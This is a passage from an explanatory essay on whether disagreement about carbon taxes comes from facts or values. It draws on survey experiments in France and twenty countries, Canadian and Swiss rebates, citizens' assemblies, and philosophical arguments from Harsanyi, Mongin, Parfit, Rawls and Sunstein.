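| Gain | To gain | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Gain | No effect | 22% | 63% | 15% |
| Gain | To lose | 12% | 18% | 70% |
| Loss | To gain | 16% | 3% | 81% |
| Loss | No effect | 5% | 50% | 46% |
| Loss | To lose | 1% | 5% | 94% |

Only 12% of the pessimists who received good news came to expect a gain, while 81% of the optimists who received bad news came to expect a loss. The 81% figure comes from only a few dozen people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

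People can have good reason to reject the prediction, since they may know things about their heating bills that the researchers don't, such as that wind blows through the kitchen walls. But about five in six of the people who were told they would likely gain should in fact have gained, and only a quarter of them came to expect it. Douenne and Fabre also looked at households with large predicted gains or losses, for whom the prediction was right about 99% of the time, and found that the pessimists among them were no easier to convince.

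Distrust could explain much of this without anyone being irrational, as when Ben suspected that Anna was a lobbyist. It can also make bad news more convincing than good news. Suppose Claire thinks she has a 20% chance of gaining from the tax. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that the researchers tell everybody they will gain. If the researchers are honest, their prediction is right five times in six. When they tell her she will gain, her probability should rise to only 28%, compared with 56% if she trusted them completely. Suppose Marc is just as suspicious but 80% sure he will gain, and they tell him he will lose. Researchers who only gave good news would never say that, so he can conclude that they are honest. His probability should fall to 44%, a change of 36 points compared with Claire's eight.

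People may also doubt the government more than they doubt the researchers. Douenne and Fabre cite an American survey in which 51% of people did not trust the government to pay the dividends it promised from a carbon tax. Anyone who expects to pay the tax but not receive the dividend is right to expect a loss. The researchers calculated what would happen if the plan worked as described, while many respondents were probably predicting what a French government would do.

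Douenne and Fabre think motivated reasoning also played a part, meaning that people believed what suited a conclusion they had already reached. Among people whose first guess contradicted the prediction, those who approved of the tax from the start were about 16 percentage points more likely to correct it than those who opposed it. Members of the Yellow Vests were less likely to correct it than the movement's opponents. These group comparisons are less secure than the average result because they depend more on the choice of statistical model. Opponents may also trust the government less, which would lead them to discount good news even without motivated reasoning. The published abstract lists distrust, uncertainty and motivated reasoning as possible explanations without favoring one.

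### Twenty countries

France in early 2019 was an extreme case, but Fabre later worked on a much larger survey. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) questioned more than 40,000 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022 for *Fighting Climate Change*, which the American Economic Review published in 2025. At least three quarters of respondents in every country agreed that climate change is an important problem. But in the high-income countries, only 37% supported a carbon tax with equal cash payments, and people who knew more about climate change were hardly more likely to support climate policies. This counts against the simplest version of mistake theory, in which people vote against carbon taxes because they don't believe in global warming.

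Beliefs about the policies themselves predicted support much better. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues combined people's views on the carbon tax, a ban on combustion-engine cars and a program of green infrastructure. They then estimated how much of the variation in support each belief accounted for:

| Belief | Share of variation in support |
|---|---|
| My own household would lose | 14.5% |
| The policies would reduce emissions | 14.0% |
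| The policies would reduce pollution | 10.1% |
| People on low incomes would lose | 8.3% |
| The policies would help the economy | 4.4% |
| Worry about the consequences of climate change | 4.2% |
| Climate change is real and caused by humans | 2.0% |

Together with other beliefs and personal characteristics, these accounted for 70% of the variation. Personal characteristics alone, such as age, income, politics and car use, accounted for only 17%.

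This appears to be strong evidence for Friedman's view. Fuchs and colleagues found the opposite among economists, whose values predicted their opinions better than their estimates did. Most of the beliefs in the table are predictions, so people who shared a model would agree on them. Even the concern for people on low incomes may be a value that most citizens share, in which case they disagree only about whether a policy would hurt the poor.

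But people's opinions of a policy may partly shape their beliefs about its effects. Someone who dislikes a policy for other reasons may find it easy to believe that it won't work, will hurt the poor and will cost her money. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested for this by paying some of a separate group of 1,000 Americans for correct answers. The payments barely changed the answers, or how closely beliefs matched support for the policies. Like the payments for accurate inflation forecasts, this test can detect exaggeration but can't rule out that people sincerely believe what suits them.

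In an experiment, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues showed random groups of respondents a short video about the damage climate change would do in their country, a five-minute video about how three climate policies work, or both. The first video made people more willing to donate to a reforestation charity and sign a petition, but did little to increase their support for the policies. The second explained how the policies would affect emissions and who would gain or lose, and it raised support. Learning about a policy's effects can therefore change people's minds, at least when someone explains the mechanism instead of just stating a conclusion.

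Accurate information doesn't always increase support for a carbon tax. Behringer, Endres and Korsinnek (2025), in *Cost perceptions and the support for carbon pricing*, told people the current and future costs to them of a carbon price. Participants tended to overestimate the current cost, and learning the true figure made them more accepting. They underestimated the future cost, and learning that figure made them less accepting. Advocates could raise support with a true statement by publishing only the current cost, but people who knew both figures might be no more favorable than before.

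The survey also suggests that many people don't want what economists usually recommend. In the high-income countries, support rose to 54% when the cash payments went to the poorest households and to 63% when the revenue paid for environmental infrastructure. People might simply have different values about who deserves the money. They might also doubt that a higher price will make anyone drive less, and if so, they will think the tax helps the climate only if the government spends the revenue on environmental projects. From a shared model, they would learn how much the price alone helps the climate, and some of them might then prefer the cash.

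### Fairness and efficiency in other taxes

Stefanie Stantcheva, a Harvard economist who also worked on the 20-country study, had earlier asked Americans how they think about income and estate taxes. Her 2021 paper, *Understanding Tax Policy*, separated beliefs about efficiency, such as whether higher taxes make people work less, from views about fairness and about who gains from redistribution. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about all of these, but their views about fairness, redistribution and the government together accounted for much more of the gap between the parties on tax policy than their beliefs about efficiency did.

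Her experiments gave similar results. A video about how taxes redistribute income increased support for taxing the rich more, while a video about the economic costs of taxes had little effect. If this is also true of carbon taxes, most voters aren't arguing about whether the tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions, so an economist who proves that it is won't settle their disagreement.

Whether a tax on the rich would leave the middle class better off is a question about effects, although it concerns distribution. So is whether the government would waste the money. Two people who both want to help the middle class might disagree about the estate tax because one of them thinks the government would spend the revenue badly. So the parties may not disagree mainly about values. Disagreements about fairness in the strict sense, such as whether people have a right to pass on everything they earned,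 are a smaller category, and they are the only ones sure to remain if people agreed on the effects.

### Real rebates in Canada and Switzerland

Survey respondents have to imagine the dividend. If they doubt it because they distrust promises, receiving the money should convince them. Switzerland and Canada both returned carbon tax revenue directly to residents, so their experience provides a test.

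Switzerland and Canada have paid their carbon tax rebates in very different ways. The Swiss government taxes heating fuels and returns part of the revenue as a discount on people's health insurance bills, where it is easy to miss. Canada introduced its federal fuel charge in 2019 and first paid rebates through the annual tax return. From 2022 it paid them quarterly, mostly directly into bank accounts.

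The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and colleagues studied carbon tax rebates in Canada and Switzerland in 2022. People in both countries underestimated how much they received, as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report. When the researchers told them the true amount, support for the tax rose very slightly in Switzerland and fell in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Mildenberger and colleagues concluded that partisan identity shaped people's attitudes more than anything else did.

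The fall in Canada is understandable, because people can't tell from the rebate alone whether they gain. They also need to know how much carbon tax they pay, and hardly anyone adds up the tax on a year's gasoline and heating. Someone who reads that his family received C$600 might reasonably assume that the government took at least that much, especially if he already distrusts it. A complete model would include both numbers, but these experiments gave people only the rebate.

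Canadian politicians argued for years about whether the carbon tax left households better or worse off, and both sides cited the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyzes public finances for Canada's parliament. The Liberal government quoted the office's estimate that most households received more in rebates than they paid in carbon charges. The Conservative opposition quoted a broader estimate from the same office that included lower wages and investment income, under which most households would eventually lose.

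In 2024 the office admitted that its broader estimate had mistakenly included the effects of a separate carbon price on industry. Correcting the error reduced the estimated losses but did not eliminate them. Neither estimate counted the benefit of preventing climate damage. The two sides disagreed mostly about scope, since they could accept both figures and still argue about which one answered the question "Am I better off?" A shared model would include wages, rebates and climate damage, so at least neither party could quote only the part it liked.

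The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised for years to "axe the tax," but a Liberal, Mark Carney, cut the consumer charge to zero. He became prime minister in March 2025, and the cut took effect on April 1, the day the charge had been due to rise from C$80 to C$95 a tonne. He kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters.

Six years of payments didn't create enough support to protect the policy, even though most households gained on the narrower measure. Canadians also had other reasons to be angry, including high inflation and a government that had been in office for almost a decade, so we can't tell how much of the carbon charge's unpopularity came from its effects. But the repeal is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will realize they are gaining once they receive the money.

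### When people have time to discuss

Survey respondents get a few sentences or a short video and can't ask questions, while members of a citizens' assembly have months to learn about a policy. After the Yellow Vest protests, the French government set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 people chosen by lottery met between October 2019 and June 2020. They questioned experts and looked for socially fair ways to cut France's emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030.

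The convention made 149 proposals, including compulsory energy renovation of buildings, but declined to recommend a higher carbon tax. Its members knew far more than ordinary voters about what such a tax would do, so ignorance doesn't explain their decision very well. They may have predicted that another increase would restart the protests, which is a judgment about effects. They may also have thought it unfair to let rich people pay to keep polluting while others had to change how they lived. The 20-country survey found a similar preference for rules over prices. In the high-income countries, 60% of people supported keeping polluting cars out of city centers, a much larger share than supported the carbon tax with equal payments.

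An Irish assembly came to a different conclusion. In 2017, 80% of its members said they would be willing to pay more tax on carbon-intensive activities, on conditions that included spending the revenue on the transition away from fossil fuels and exempting the poorest households. The French members might have accepted a tax like that in a calmer year. The two assemblies show that informed citizens can support or oppose a carbon tax, but they don't show whether the members disagreed about facts, values or the kind of tax they had in mind.

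In 2021, a deliberative poll called America in One Room surveyed nearly 1,000 Americans before and after they discussed climate and energy policy online in small groups. Participants from both parties moved towards supporting stronger action on emissions.

We can't attribute such changes to facts alone, because people in these groups also hear moral arguments and meet people they would normally avoid. They may also learn that their own views are popular. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies but guessed, on average, that only 37% did. A Republican who discovers that half the room agrees with her may find it easier to say what she thinks, even if she has learned nothing about carbon taxes.

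Ordinary political debate can instead reduce support for carbon taxes. Voters in Washington State rejected them in 2016 and 2018, and Anderson, Marinescu and Shor estimate in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* that the campaigns lowered support by 20 percentage points. Some voters may have heard misleading advertisements, while others may have realized for the first time that their fuel would cost more.

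### When values shape beliefs

Besides influencing people's opinions of a policy directly, values can influence their beliefs about its effects. *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) tested whether values influence beliefs in an experiment on American adults in January 2020. One group answered factual questions about six contested issues, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. Another group answered the same questions after saying how far they agreed with moral statements about those issues.

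The moral questions contained no new information. On average the two groups gave almost identical factual answers, because opposite shifts on the left and right offset each other. After thinking about their values, people on each side gave answers closer to their own side's average. Offering people a chance to donate to related charities, or to influence someone else's donation, didn't change their beliefs.

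The experiment didn't cover climate policy, and it measured only the extra effect of thinking about values for a few minutes. People's beliefs may have matched their values long before the survey began. Another, more innocent explanation is that a moral question about abortion may have reminded people of facts they had read, and those on each side have probably read different things. Either way, they reported different factual beliefs without receiving new evidence.

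Values may also affect whose arguments people listen to. Bonomi (2026), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, gave Americans an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, either alone or from a source that also took a position on abortion. People who disagreed with the source about abortion found the argument much less persuasive. Compared with support after the trade argument alone, their support for joining was 13 points lower when the argument was in favor and 20 points higher when it was against. Agreeing with the source about abortion made almost no difference.

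If people used a source's moral views only to judge its trustworthiness, moral agreement should also increase persuasion. Bonomi therefore suspects that people distance themselves from a speaker whose morals they reject. A voter who dislikes environmental activists might do the same when one correctly explains that she would gain from a dividend.

All this makes it hard to say what share of the disagreement about a carbon tax is factual. Suppose Anna's support for the tax is 80 out of 100 and Ben's is 20. If Ben came to share all of Anna's beliefs about the tax's effects, his support would rise to 60, so factual disagreement seems to explain 40 of the 60 points between them, or two thirds. But suppose Ben is pessimistic about the effects only because he dislikes government. Suppose also that if he had shared Anna's values from the start, he would have formed her beliefs and supported the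 tax as much as she does. Then values explain all 60 points. The two shares add up to 167% because 40 of the points depend on both beliefs and values and are counted twice.

The Washington result has the same ambiguity. Ideology accounted for 90% of the variation in votes between precincts, but conservatives and liberals may have voted differently partly because they expected different effects. Averaging over whole precincts also hides most of the disagreement between neighbors.

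Whether people with a shared model would agree depends on how much of the gap would close if Ben really adopted Anna's beliefs. In the example, two thirds of it would. That figure stays the same even if Ben's values made him pessimistic, because a false belief is still false when it has a political cause. A leaflet may close less of the gap, since Ben may not believe it. If an experiment does convince a few people like Ben, they will probably be the ones who disliked government least, so their reaction may be a poor guide to how the others would vote.

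## Whether reasoning could remove differences in values

Suppose Anna and Ben share a model of the carbon tax, expect the same growth, are equally averse to inequality and count the same people. They differ only in pure time preference, which is 0.1% a year for Anna and 1.5% for Ben. As before, Anna would pay up to $249 today to prevent $1,000 of harm a century from now, and Ben would pay up to $63. They already agree on the facts about the tax, so more facts won't bring them together, and the question is whether better reasoning could.

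### Three ways to end a disagreement

The claim that most political disagreement could in principle be resolved has more than one meaning. It may mean that more evidence would end the disagreement, as Friedman thought about economic policy. Surveys of economists and experiments on voters can test this version.

People who say reasoning could remove differences in values may mean that everyone would come to share the same values if they reflected with full information and made no mistakes. Nobody has reflected under those conditions, so no survey can directly show that this would happen. Supporting the claim requires a philosophical argument that some values are irrational, or that reflection would lead everyone to the same values.

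Or they may mean that people could choose a policy by a procedure they all accept as fair, such as a vote. People would have to agree on the procedure and accept its result, but they could keep their values. Anna and Ben could toss a coin tomorrow between a tax of $249 and one of $63, even if a lifetime of reflection wouldn't reduce their disagreement. But agreeing to toss a coin wouldn't show that either of them is wrong about the future.

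The word "most" is also a problem, because the answer depends on how we count. Suppose Anna wants a tax of $249 a tonne and Ben wants $63, and we ask whether the tax should be at least $10, at least $20, and so on up to $300. They disagree on the 18 questions from $70 to $240, which is 60% of the list. If the list continues to $1,000, they disagree on the same 18 questions out of 100, so they now agree on most of them, although neither has changed their mind. Similarly, if a committee argues about nine forecasts and one discount rate, most of its disputes are factual, but the discount rate may decide how everyone votes.

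### Citizens who don't favor their own values

Taylor and Bosworth argue that people who were both rational and reasonable, in senses they define, could not go on disagreeing about policy. Their argument has these steps:

1. A rational person gives no extra weight to evidence or to a prior just because it is her own.
2. A reasonable citizen gives no extra weight in public debate to her own interests or values just because they are hers.
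3. Her reasons for supporting a policy must therefore be ones that don't depend on who is doing the reasoning.
4. It is common knowledge that everyone reasons like this and states their conclusions honestly.
5. So they can't persistently disagree about which policy is best justified.

The first premise comes from research on Aumann's theorem. The second is an interpretation of John Rawls, who thought citizens should justify their basic laws to one another with reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook.

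In Taylor and Bosworth's view, a libertarian and a socialist can keep their values and go on disagreeing about which society would be morally best. But if both are looking for a fair compromise between everyone's values, they should recommend the same amount of redistribution. If they don't, at least one of them must be giving extra weight to their own view.

In the same way, Anna can't argue for a $249 tax on the grounds that she thinks later welfare matters as much as ours. She and Ben have to ask what tax would be a fair compromise between someone who would pay $249 and someone who would pay $63.

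Two impartial people could still answer that question differently. Averaging the two amounts gives $156. Averaging the two discount rates, 1.4% and 2.8%, gives 2.1%, and at that rate the harm is worth $125. Suppose Anna prefers to average the rates and Ben prefers to average the amounts. Each recommends the compromise further from their own view, so we can't accuse either of favoring their own values.

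Taylor and Bosworth could reply that Anna and Ben should now compromise between the two methods. This works well here. Averaging $156 and $125 gives about $141, averaging the equivalent discount rates gives about $140, and another round of averaging would make the difference negligible. But it works only because Anna and Ben agree on whose views to average. If Anna thinks the people of 2126 should have a say and Ben thinks only living people should, they could try to compromise on that too. But they would first have to decide whether the people of 2126 have a say in the compromise.

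Impartiality between values also seems wrong when some of them are terrible. Someone who opposes slavery shouldn't look for a fair compromise with slaveholders. We could limit the argument to reasonable values, but people with different values will disagree about which ones are reasonable.

Taylor and Bosworth accept that if we are sure reasonable people can disagree about policy, we should instead conclude that this idea of impartiality is too strict, and that it is sometimes acceptable to favor a value because it is our own. They call such reasons indexical because the reasons depend on who has them, just as the truth of "I am hungry" depends on who says it. They suggest removing the vague language from a political dispute until only indexical differences remain. Each remaining difference would be either a bias to correct or a ground for reasonable disagreement.

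Ben's time preference might be indexical. If he gives priority to his own generation, someone in 2126 who reasons as he does will give priority to hers. His reason fails the test if people of every generation have to be able to accept it, but it may pass if only people alive now do, since everyone in the debate belongs to roughly the same generation as Ben.

The reverse argument seems at least as convincing as the original. Taylor and Bosworth don't offer their argument as practical advice. They point out that someone who applied it naively among ordinary, partial people would end up agreeing with whoever she had talked to last.

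### Adding up everyone's preferences

A compromise needs some way to combine people's preferences. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved that under fairly modest conditions it has to be a weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the conditions precisely. In plain terms, they are:

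- Everyone uses the same probabilities.
- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the same probability-weighted sum that Anna and Ben used to score policies.
- An observer who ranks policies for society as a whole also uses expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the observer is too. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

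The observer's utility W must then be

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utilities, the weights a₁ to aₙ are all positive and b is a constant.

Why must the utilities add up? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the reason without difficult mathematics, and we can adapt their method to home insulation. Suppose a government will toss a coin to decide whose house to insulate. Under one plan, it insulates both Maria's and Tom's houses if the coin lands heads, and neither if it lands tails. Under the other, it insulates only Maria's on heads and only Tom's on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance of a warmer house under either plan. If they care only about their own houses, they are both indifferent, so the observer must be indifferent too:

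½W(both) + ½W(neither) = ½W(only Maria's) + ½W(only Tom's)

If we set the value of insulating neither house at zero, insulating both is worth exactly as much as insulating Maria's plus insulating Tom's.

Someone who dislikes inequality might object that the first plan is better because it never leaves one neighbor warm and the other cold. She could follow people's unanimous preferences about final outcomes but not about gambles, and then the theorem wouldn't apply to her.

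People who accept all the conditions can still disagree about the weights. Mongin and Pivato emphasize that each observer may have a different set of weights. Harsanyi recognized this in 1955, and they regret that he later abandoned the insight. They also mention that the "individuals" in the theorem can be successive generations, in which case the weights act as discount factors. If today's generation has a weight of 1, Anna gives people a century from now a weight of about 0.90 and Ben about 0.23. Both can satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions, so his theorem doesn't determine which of them is right.

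Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that adding a principle of impartiality makes the weights equal. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The principle would settle the dispute almost entirely in Anna's favor, although she would also have to give up her last 0.1%. But Ben already rejects it when the people involved live at different times, so it gives him no new reason to change his mind.

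Some disagreements about weights are partly factual. In the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. We make mistakes about this, especially with people whose backgrounds are very different from ours, but he argues that these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless. Two observers who disagree about whether a $60 fuel bill hurts a driver more than a flooded field hurts a farmer could learn more about the driver's and the farmer's lives. Harsanyi concedes that some comparisons may be impossible, such as how much the admirers of a very obscure kind of art enjoy it. But this kind of evidence wouldn't change Ben's view, because he already agrees that a headache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today.

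The economist Amartya Sen also pointed out that the utilities in the theorem describe people's choices between risky prospects and need not measure their well-being. The theorem allows utility to equal well-being, for example, or the square root of well-being. Suppose one policy gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other none. If utility equals well-being, the policies tie. If it equals the square root, total utility is about 4.5 under the equal policy and 3.2 under the unequal one.

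Still, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem, together with impartiality, connects risk within a life to inequality between lives, which people often treat as separate questions. Anyone who thinks it is better for a person to be cautious with her own well-being must also give priority to people who are worse off. So if Anna and Ben accepted all these conditions and agreed about risk within a life, they would also have to agree about inequality.

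### Unanimous support for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem fails if people use different probabilities. Suppose a struggling steelworks will keep half its workers if there is no carbon tax. With the tax, it will either close or switch to clean steel and hire everyone back. Anna hopes the plant will close because she wants the valley to be quiet again. Ben wants the jobs. Both score their preferred outcome at +1, the other at −1 and the present situation at 0.

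Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that the tax will close the plant, while Ben thinks the chance is 20%. Each therefore gives the tax an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and both vote for it. But they can't both be right about the probability. If they agreed on 80%, Ben would oppose the tax, and if they agreed on 20%, Anna would. No shared probability would lead both of them to prefer the tax.

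The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives the example of a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbor. Some people hope and expect that the bridge will end the old way of life. The others expect it to make life a little more convenient, and are glad that the old way of life will survive. Mongin argues that their unanimous support gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because their reasons for wanting it conflict.

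He also proved that spurious unanimity makes it impossible to combine preferences as Harsanyi did. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities but agree about at least one choice, no observer can rank policies by expected utility and always follow the pair's unanimous preferences. So Anna and Ben may need a shared model for any weighted sum to follow their unanimous preferences, even though the model doesn't determine the weights.

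One possible solution is to respect unanimity only when people agree on both probabilities and values. Mongin shows that this can still go wrong if they haven't shared their evidence. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both balls are white. Each person thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's ball was white, so both say there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn was even. An observer who hears both answers can work out that each of them drew a white ball, so the number is two, which is certainly even. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would correct themselves.

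### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Some philosophers think that reason can both combine people's values and show that some of those values are mistaken. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were fully rational. He thought that claims about such reasons could be true only if fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that we could have "some confidence" that they would (quoted in Sobel 1999, *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*). Smith based this confidence partly on the fact that moral arguments often persuade people.

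Sobel replied that Smith hadn't justified either claim. People who persuade each other usually already share a lot, including their upbringing and culture, so their success may not be good evidence about people who share only rationality. Smith's theory also requires all fully rational people to agree. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that, given this requirement, a single fully rational person who didn't want to act morally would cast doubt on the existence of moral facts. The weaker claim that most political disagreement is resolvable could still be true if a few such people existed.

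In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concluded that his original account of how we can criticize people's most basic desires was wrong. He now tries to base a better account on the nature of agency.

Derek Parfit also thought that nearly everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He gave a famous example of a preference that seems irrational even though it is consistent. A man cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays.

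The philosopher Sharon Street defended this man. In her view, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, so a person with coherent values can be very odd without making a mistake. But it is hard to say exactly what the man is like. In one version Street considers, his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having scheduled a painful operation. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that such changes complicate the example, because they effectively set the man's earlier and later selves against each other.

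Bernard Williams, whose view was close to Street's, argued that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what they already care about could lead them to decide to do it. Such deliberation can include correcting false beliefs and imagining outcomes more vividly, so it can change people a great deal. But two people who start from different concerns may both deliberate perfectly and still want different things.

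Whether Ben's time preference is like indifference to Tuesdays depends on why he counts a pain in 2126 as only 23% as important as the same pain today. We could ask him to imagine that his daughter will fall asleep tomorrow and wake up in 2126. If he would count her pain then at 23%, he is discounting for the date alone, and Parfit's argument applies to him directly. If he would count it in full, he cares how closely people are related to him. The comparison with Tuesdays is then much weaker, because most of us think that relationships can matter.

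Suppose Ben really does discount future harms only because they come later. Parfit would say that Ben is making a mistake and would come to agree with Anna if he reflected enough. For Williams, whether Ben has a reason to change depends on what else he cares about. If Ben dislikes arbitrary distinctions, or feels that people in 1926 should have cared about him more than his own discount rate would imply, he already has a reason to change. If Ramsey was right that people discount because of a weak imagination, picturing the harm more vividly might be enough to change Ben's mind. But if none of this moves Ben, Williams would deny that he has any reason to change, even if Anna wants him to.

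So the two sides could make the same prediction about many real people who discount the future. They disagree about people who would still discount it after all this reflection, and we don't know how common such people would be. Economists who have published on discounting have thought about the question far more than most people, and the rates of pure time preference they recommended still ranged from 0% to 8%. They weren't ideally rational, but if reflection led strongly towards one answer, we would expect their recommendations to be closer together.

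Even people who came to hold the "similar" beliefs that Parfit hoped for might still disagree about a policy. If reflection lowered Ben's time preference to 0.3%, he would value the $1,000 of harm at $204, compared with Anna's $249. They would both choose a $200 tax over a $20 one, but they could still disagree about whether to raise it to $240. Millner's planners, too, could agree on a long-run discount rate and still value the same harm differently.

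### Why reasonable people may keep disagreeing

Rawls didn't expect reflection to make everyone agree, at least in a free society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he attributed lasting disagreement among reasonable people to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complicated and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter can give them different weights, and moral concepts are vague in difficult cases. How people weigh evidence and values also depends on their experience of life, which varies enormously in a modern society. Different kinds of moral considerations often support both sides of a question. And no society can make room for every value, so people have to choose between things worth having.

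A shared model would remove the burden of conflicting evidence about the tax's effects, but most of the other burdens would remain. Suppose Anna is a forester who has spent 30 years planting oaks that won't mature until long after her death, and Ben grew up in a family that went without heating to save for a future that never came. Anna might easily give more weight to the people of 2126 than Ben does, without either of them being careless or selfish.

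This doesn't mean that Anna and Ben are both right. Parfit could accept everything Rawls said about the burdens of judgment and add that ideal conditions would remove them, since people would then have unlimited time and no distorting influences. Street could accept it too, but expect some differences to remain even under those conditions. Rawls gives a good reason not to expect real people to reach agreement by reflection, but he doesn't settle whether perfectly rational people would agree.

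He does make it harder to combine the two halves of Bosworth and Taylor's argument in *The impossibility of a Bayesian liberal?* (2022). They argue that political liberalism seems to presuppose the assumptions of Aumann's theorem, but that those assumptions are incompatible with liberalism's central idea, that people can rationally agree to disagree about what makes a good life. They suggest relaxing one of the theorem's assumptions.

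Another way to reduce the tension is to separate whether people should change their beliefs when others disagree from how they should treat those others. *Disagreement public reason and epistemic abstinence* draws this distinction. Anna can remain convinced that Ben is wrong about the future and still think she owes him a justification he could accept. Rawls was mainly concerned with what citizens owe one another, and meeting those obligations need not lead them to agree on the best tax.

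His requirement was also narrower than Taylor and Bosworth's. He applied it to a society's constitution and to questions of basic justice, and said it usually doesn't apply to matters such as much tax legislation and laws controlling pollution. By that standard, Ben could vote on an ordinary carbon tax according to his own values without being unreasonable. But Rawls regarded what one generation owes the next as a question of justice, and he rejected pure time preference. Ben might therefore have to defend his 1.5% with reasons that someone born in 2100 could accept, which is much harder than defending it to his neighbors.

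## How people can agree on a policy without sharing values

Legislators who vote for the same carbon tax rarely agree about future generations, nature or fairness, but they don't need to agree on these to support it. The tax may be better than no tax by everyone's standards, or the people who gain from it may be able to compensate those who lose.

### Where three preferences overlap

Suppose Lena thinks the best carbon tax is $20 a tonne, Omar thinks it is $80 and Ruth thinks it is $200, and each prefers a tax closer to their own figure. All three prefer $20 to no tax, and all three think $250 is too much. Any increase within the range from $20 to $200 pleases Ruth and displeases Lena.

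If they vote, $80 wins. Omar and Ruth prefer it to anything lower, and Omar and Lena prefer it to anything higher. But Lena would rather have no tax than $80, since zero is $20 away from her figure and $80 is $60 away. So all three can agree that there should be a carbon tax without all supporting the one they get. If each had a veto instead, Lena would block anything above $40.

Majority voting also doesn't account for how far a person's figure is from the others. Ruth could raise hers to $2,000 and the result would still be $80. But the result depends heavily on who can vote. If two people from 2126 could vote and wanted $200, as Ruth does, that figure would win with three of the five votes.

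Their agreement on $20 still matters. A price of $20 is about the average in existing carbon pricing schemes, and most of the world's emissions have no price. If Lena, Omar and Ruth spend ten years arguing about the level and adopt nothing, all three do worse than they would have with $20.

### The same rate for different reasons

Experts on discounting also overlap in the rates they can accept. Nesje and colleagues identified 46 philosophers who had written on the subject, and 29 of them replied to a survey in 2016 and 2017. Only 11 recommended a discount rate. Ten of those could accept 2%, as could 77% of the economists who had answered the same questions earlier. The average recommendation was 2.27% in both groups.

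The two groups had different values, however. The philosophers gave more weight to later welfare, with a median pure time preference of 0.075%, compared with 0.5% for the economists. But they gave less weight to people who will be richer than we are, because their median aversion to inequality was 1.25, compared with 1 for the economists. If consumption grows by 1.7% a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2.2% for both groups.

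Nesje and colleagues put the median values into an updated version of Nordhaus's DICE model. The social cost of carbon in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'. With either set of values, the best policy would limit warming to about 1.4°C by 2100.

This agreement depends on growth. If consumption stopped growing, the philosophers would value $1,000 of harm a century from now at $928 today, and the economists would value it at $607. People whose values differ can therefore stop agreeing on a policy when the forecast changes.

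The philosophers' answers also varied widely around the medians, and no philosopher's answers matched both medians. Nesje and colleagues worked out the best policy for each of the ten philosophers who gave both values, and four of the ten policies let warming reach at least 2°C by 2100. The middle policy of the ten had a social cost of carbon of $112, about half the figure from the median values.

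The philosophers explained their answers in very different ways. One thought that time has no moral significance in itself. Another thought it acceptable, and often a duty, to give more weight to people who are closer to us. A third would set aversion to inequality at zero for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. Many were reluctant to reduce the question to a few numbers, which may be why so few chose a rate. The survey is therefore good evidence that people can reach a 2% rate from different starting points, but weak evidence that philosophers in general support that rate.

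Jaakkola and Millner (2022) point out in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* that two planners with different values may happen to calculate the same social cost of carbon, and that making each less certain of their values can then drive their figures apart. In their model, though, such uncertainty usually brought figures closer together. Planners who expected to change their minds about once every 40 years recommended a range of figures almost five times narrower than planners who expected never to change theirs.

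### Agreeing without a theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same result, and perhaps a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on basic principles. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, because they want to keep ecosystems stable, or because they hope that an obscure plant will provide a medicine.

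Sunstein was mainly interested in judges, who have to decide many cases quickly with colleagues whose moral theories they may reject. He thought they should use the least abstract reasoning that settles the case. This also lets them show respect, because nobody needs to attack what a colleague cares about most. He quotes Stephen Breyer, who helped write the federal sentencing guidelines before joining the Supreme Court. Breyer said the commission relied on past practice because there were good arguments on opposing sides. A government could choose 2% for a similar reason.

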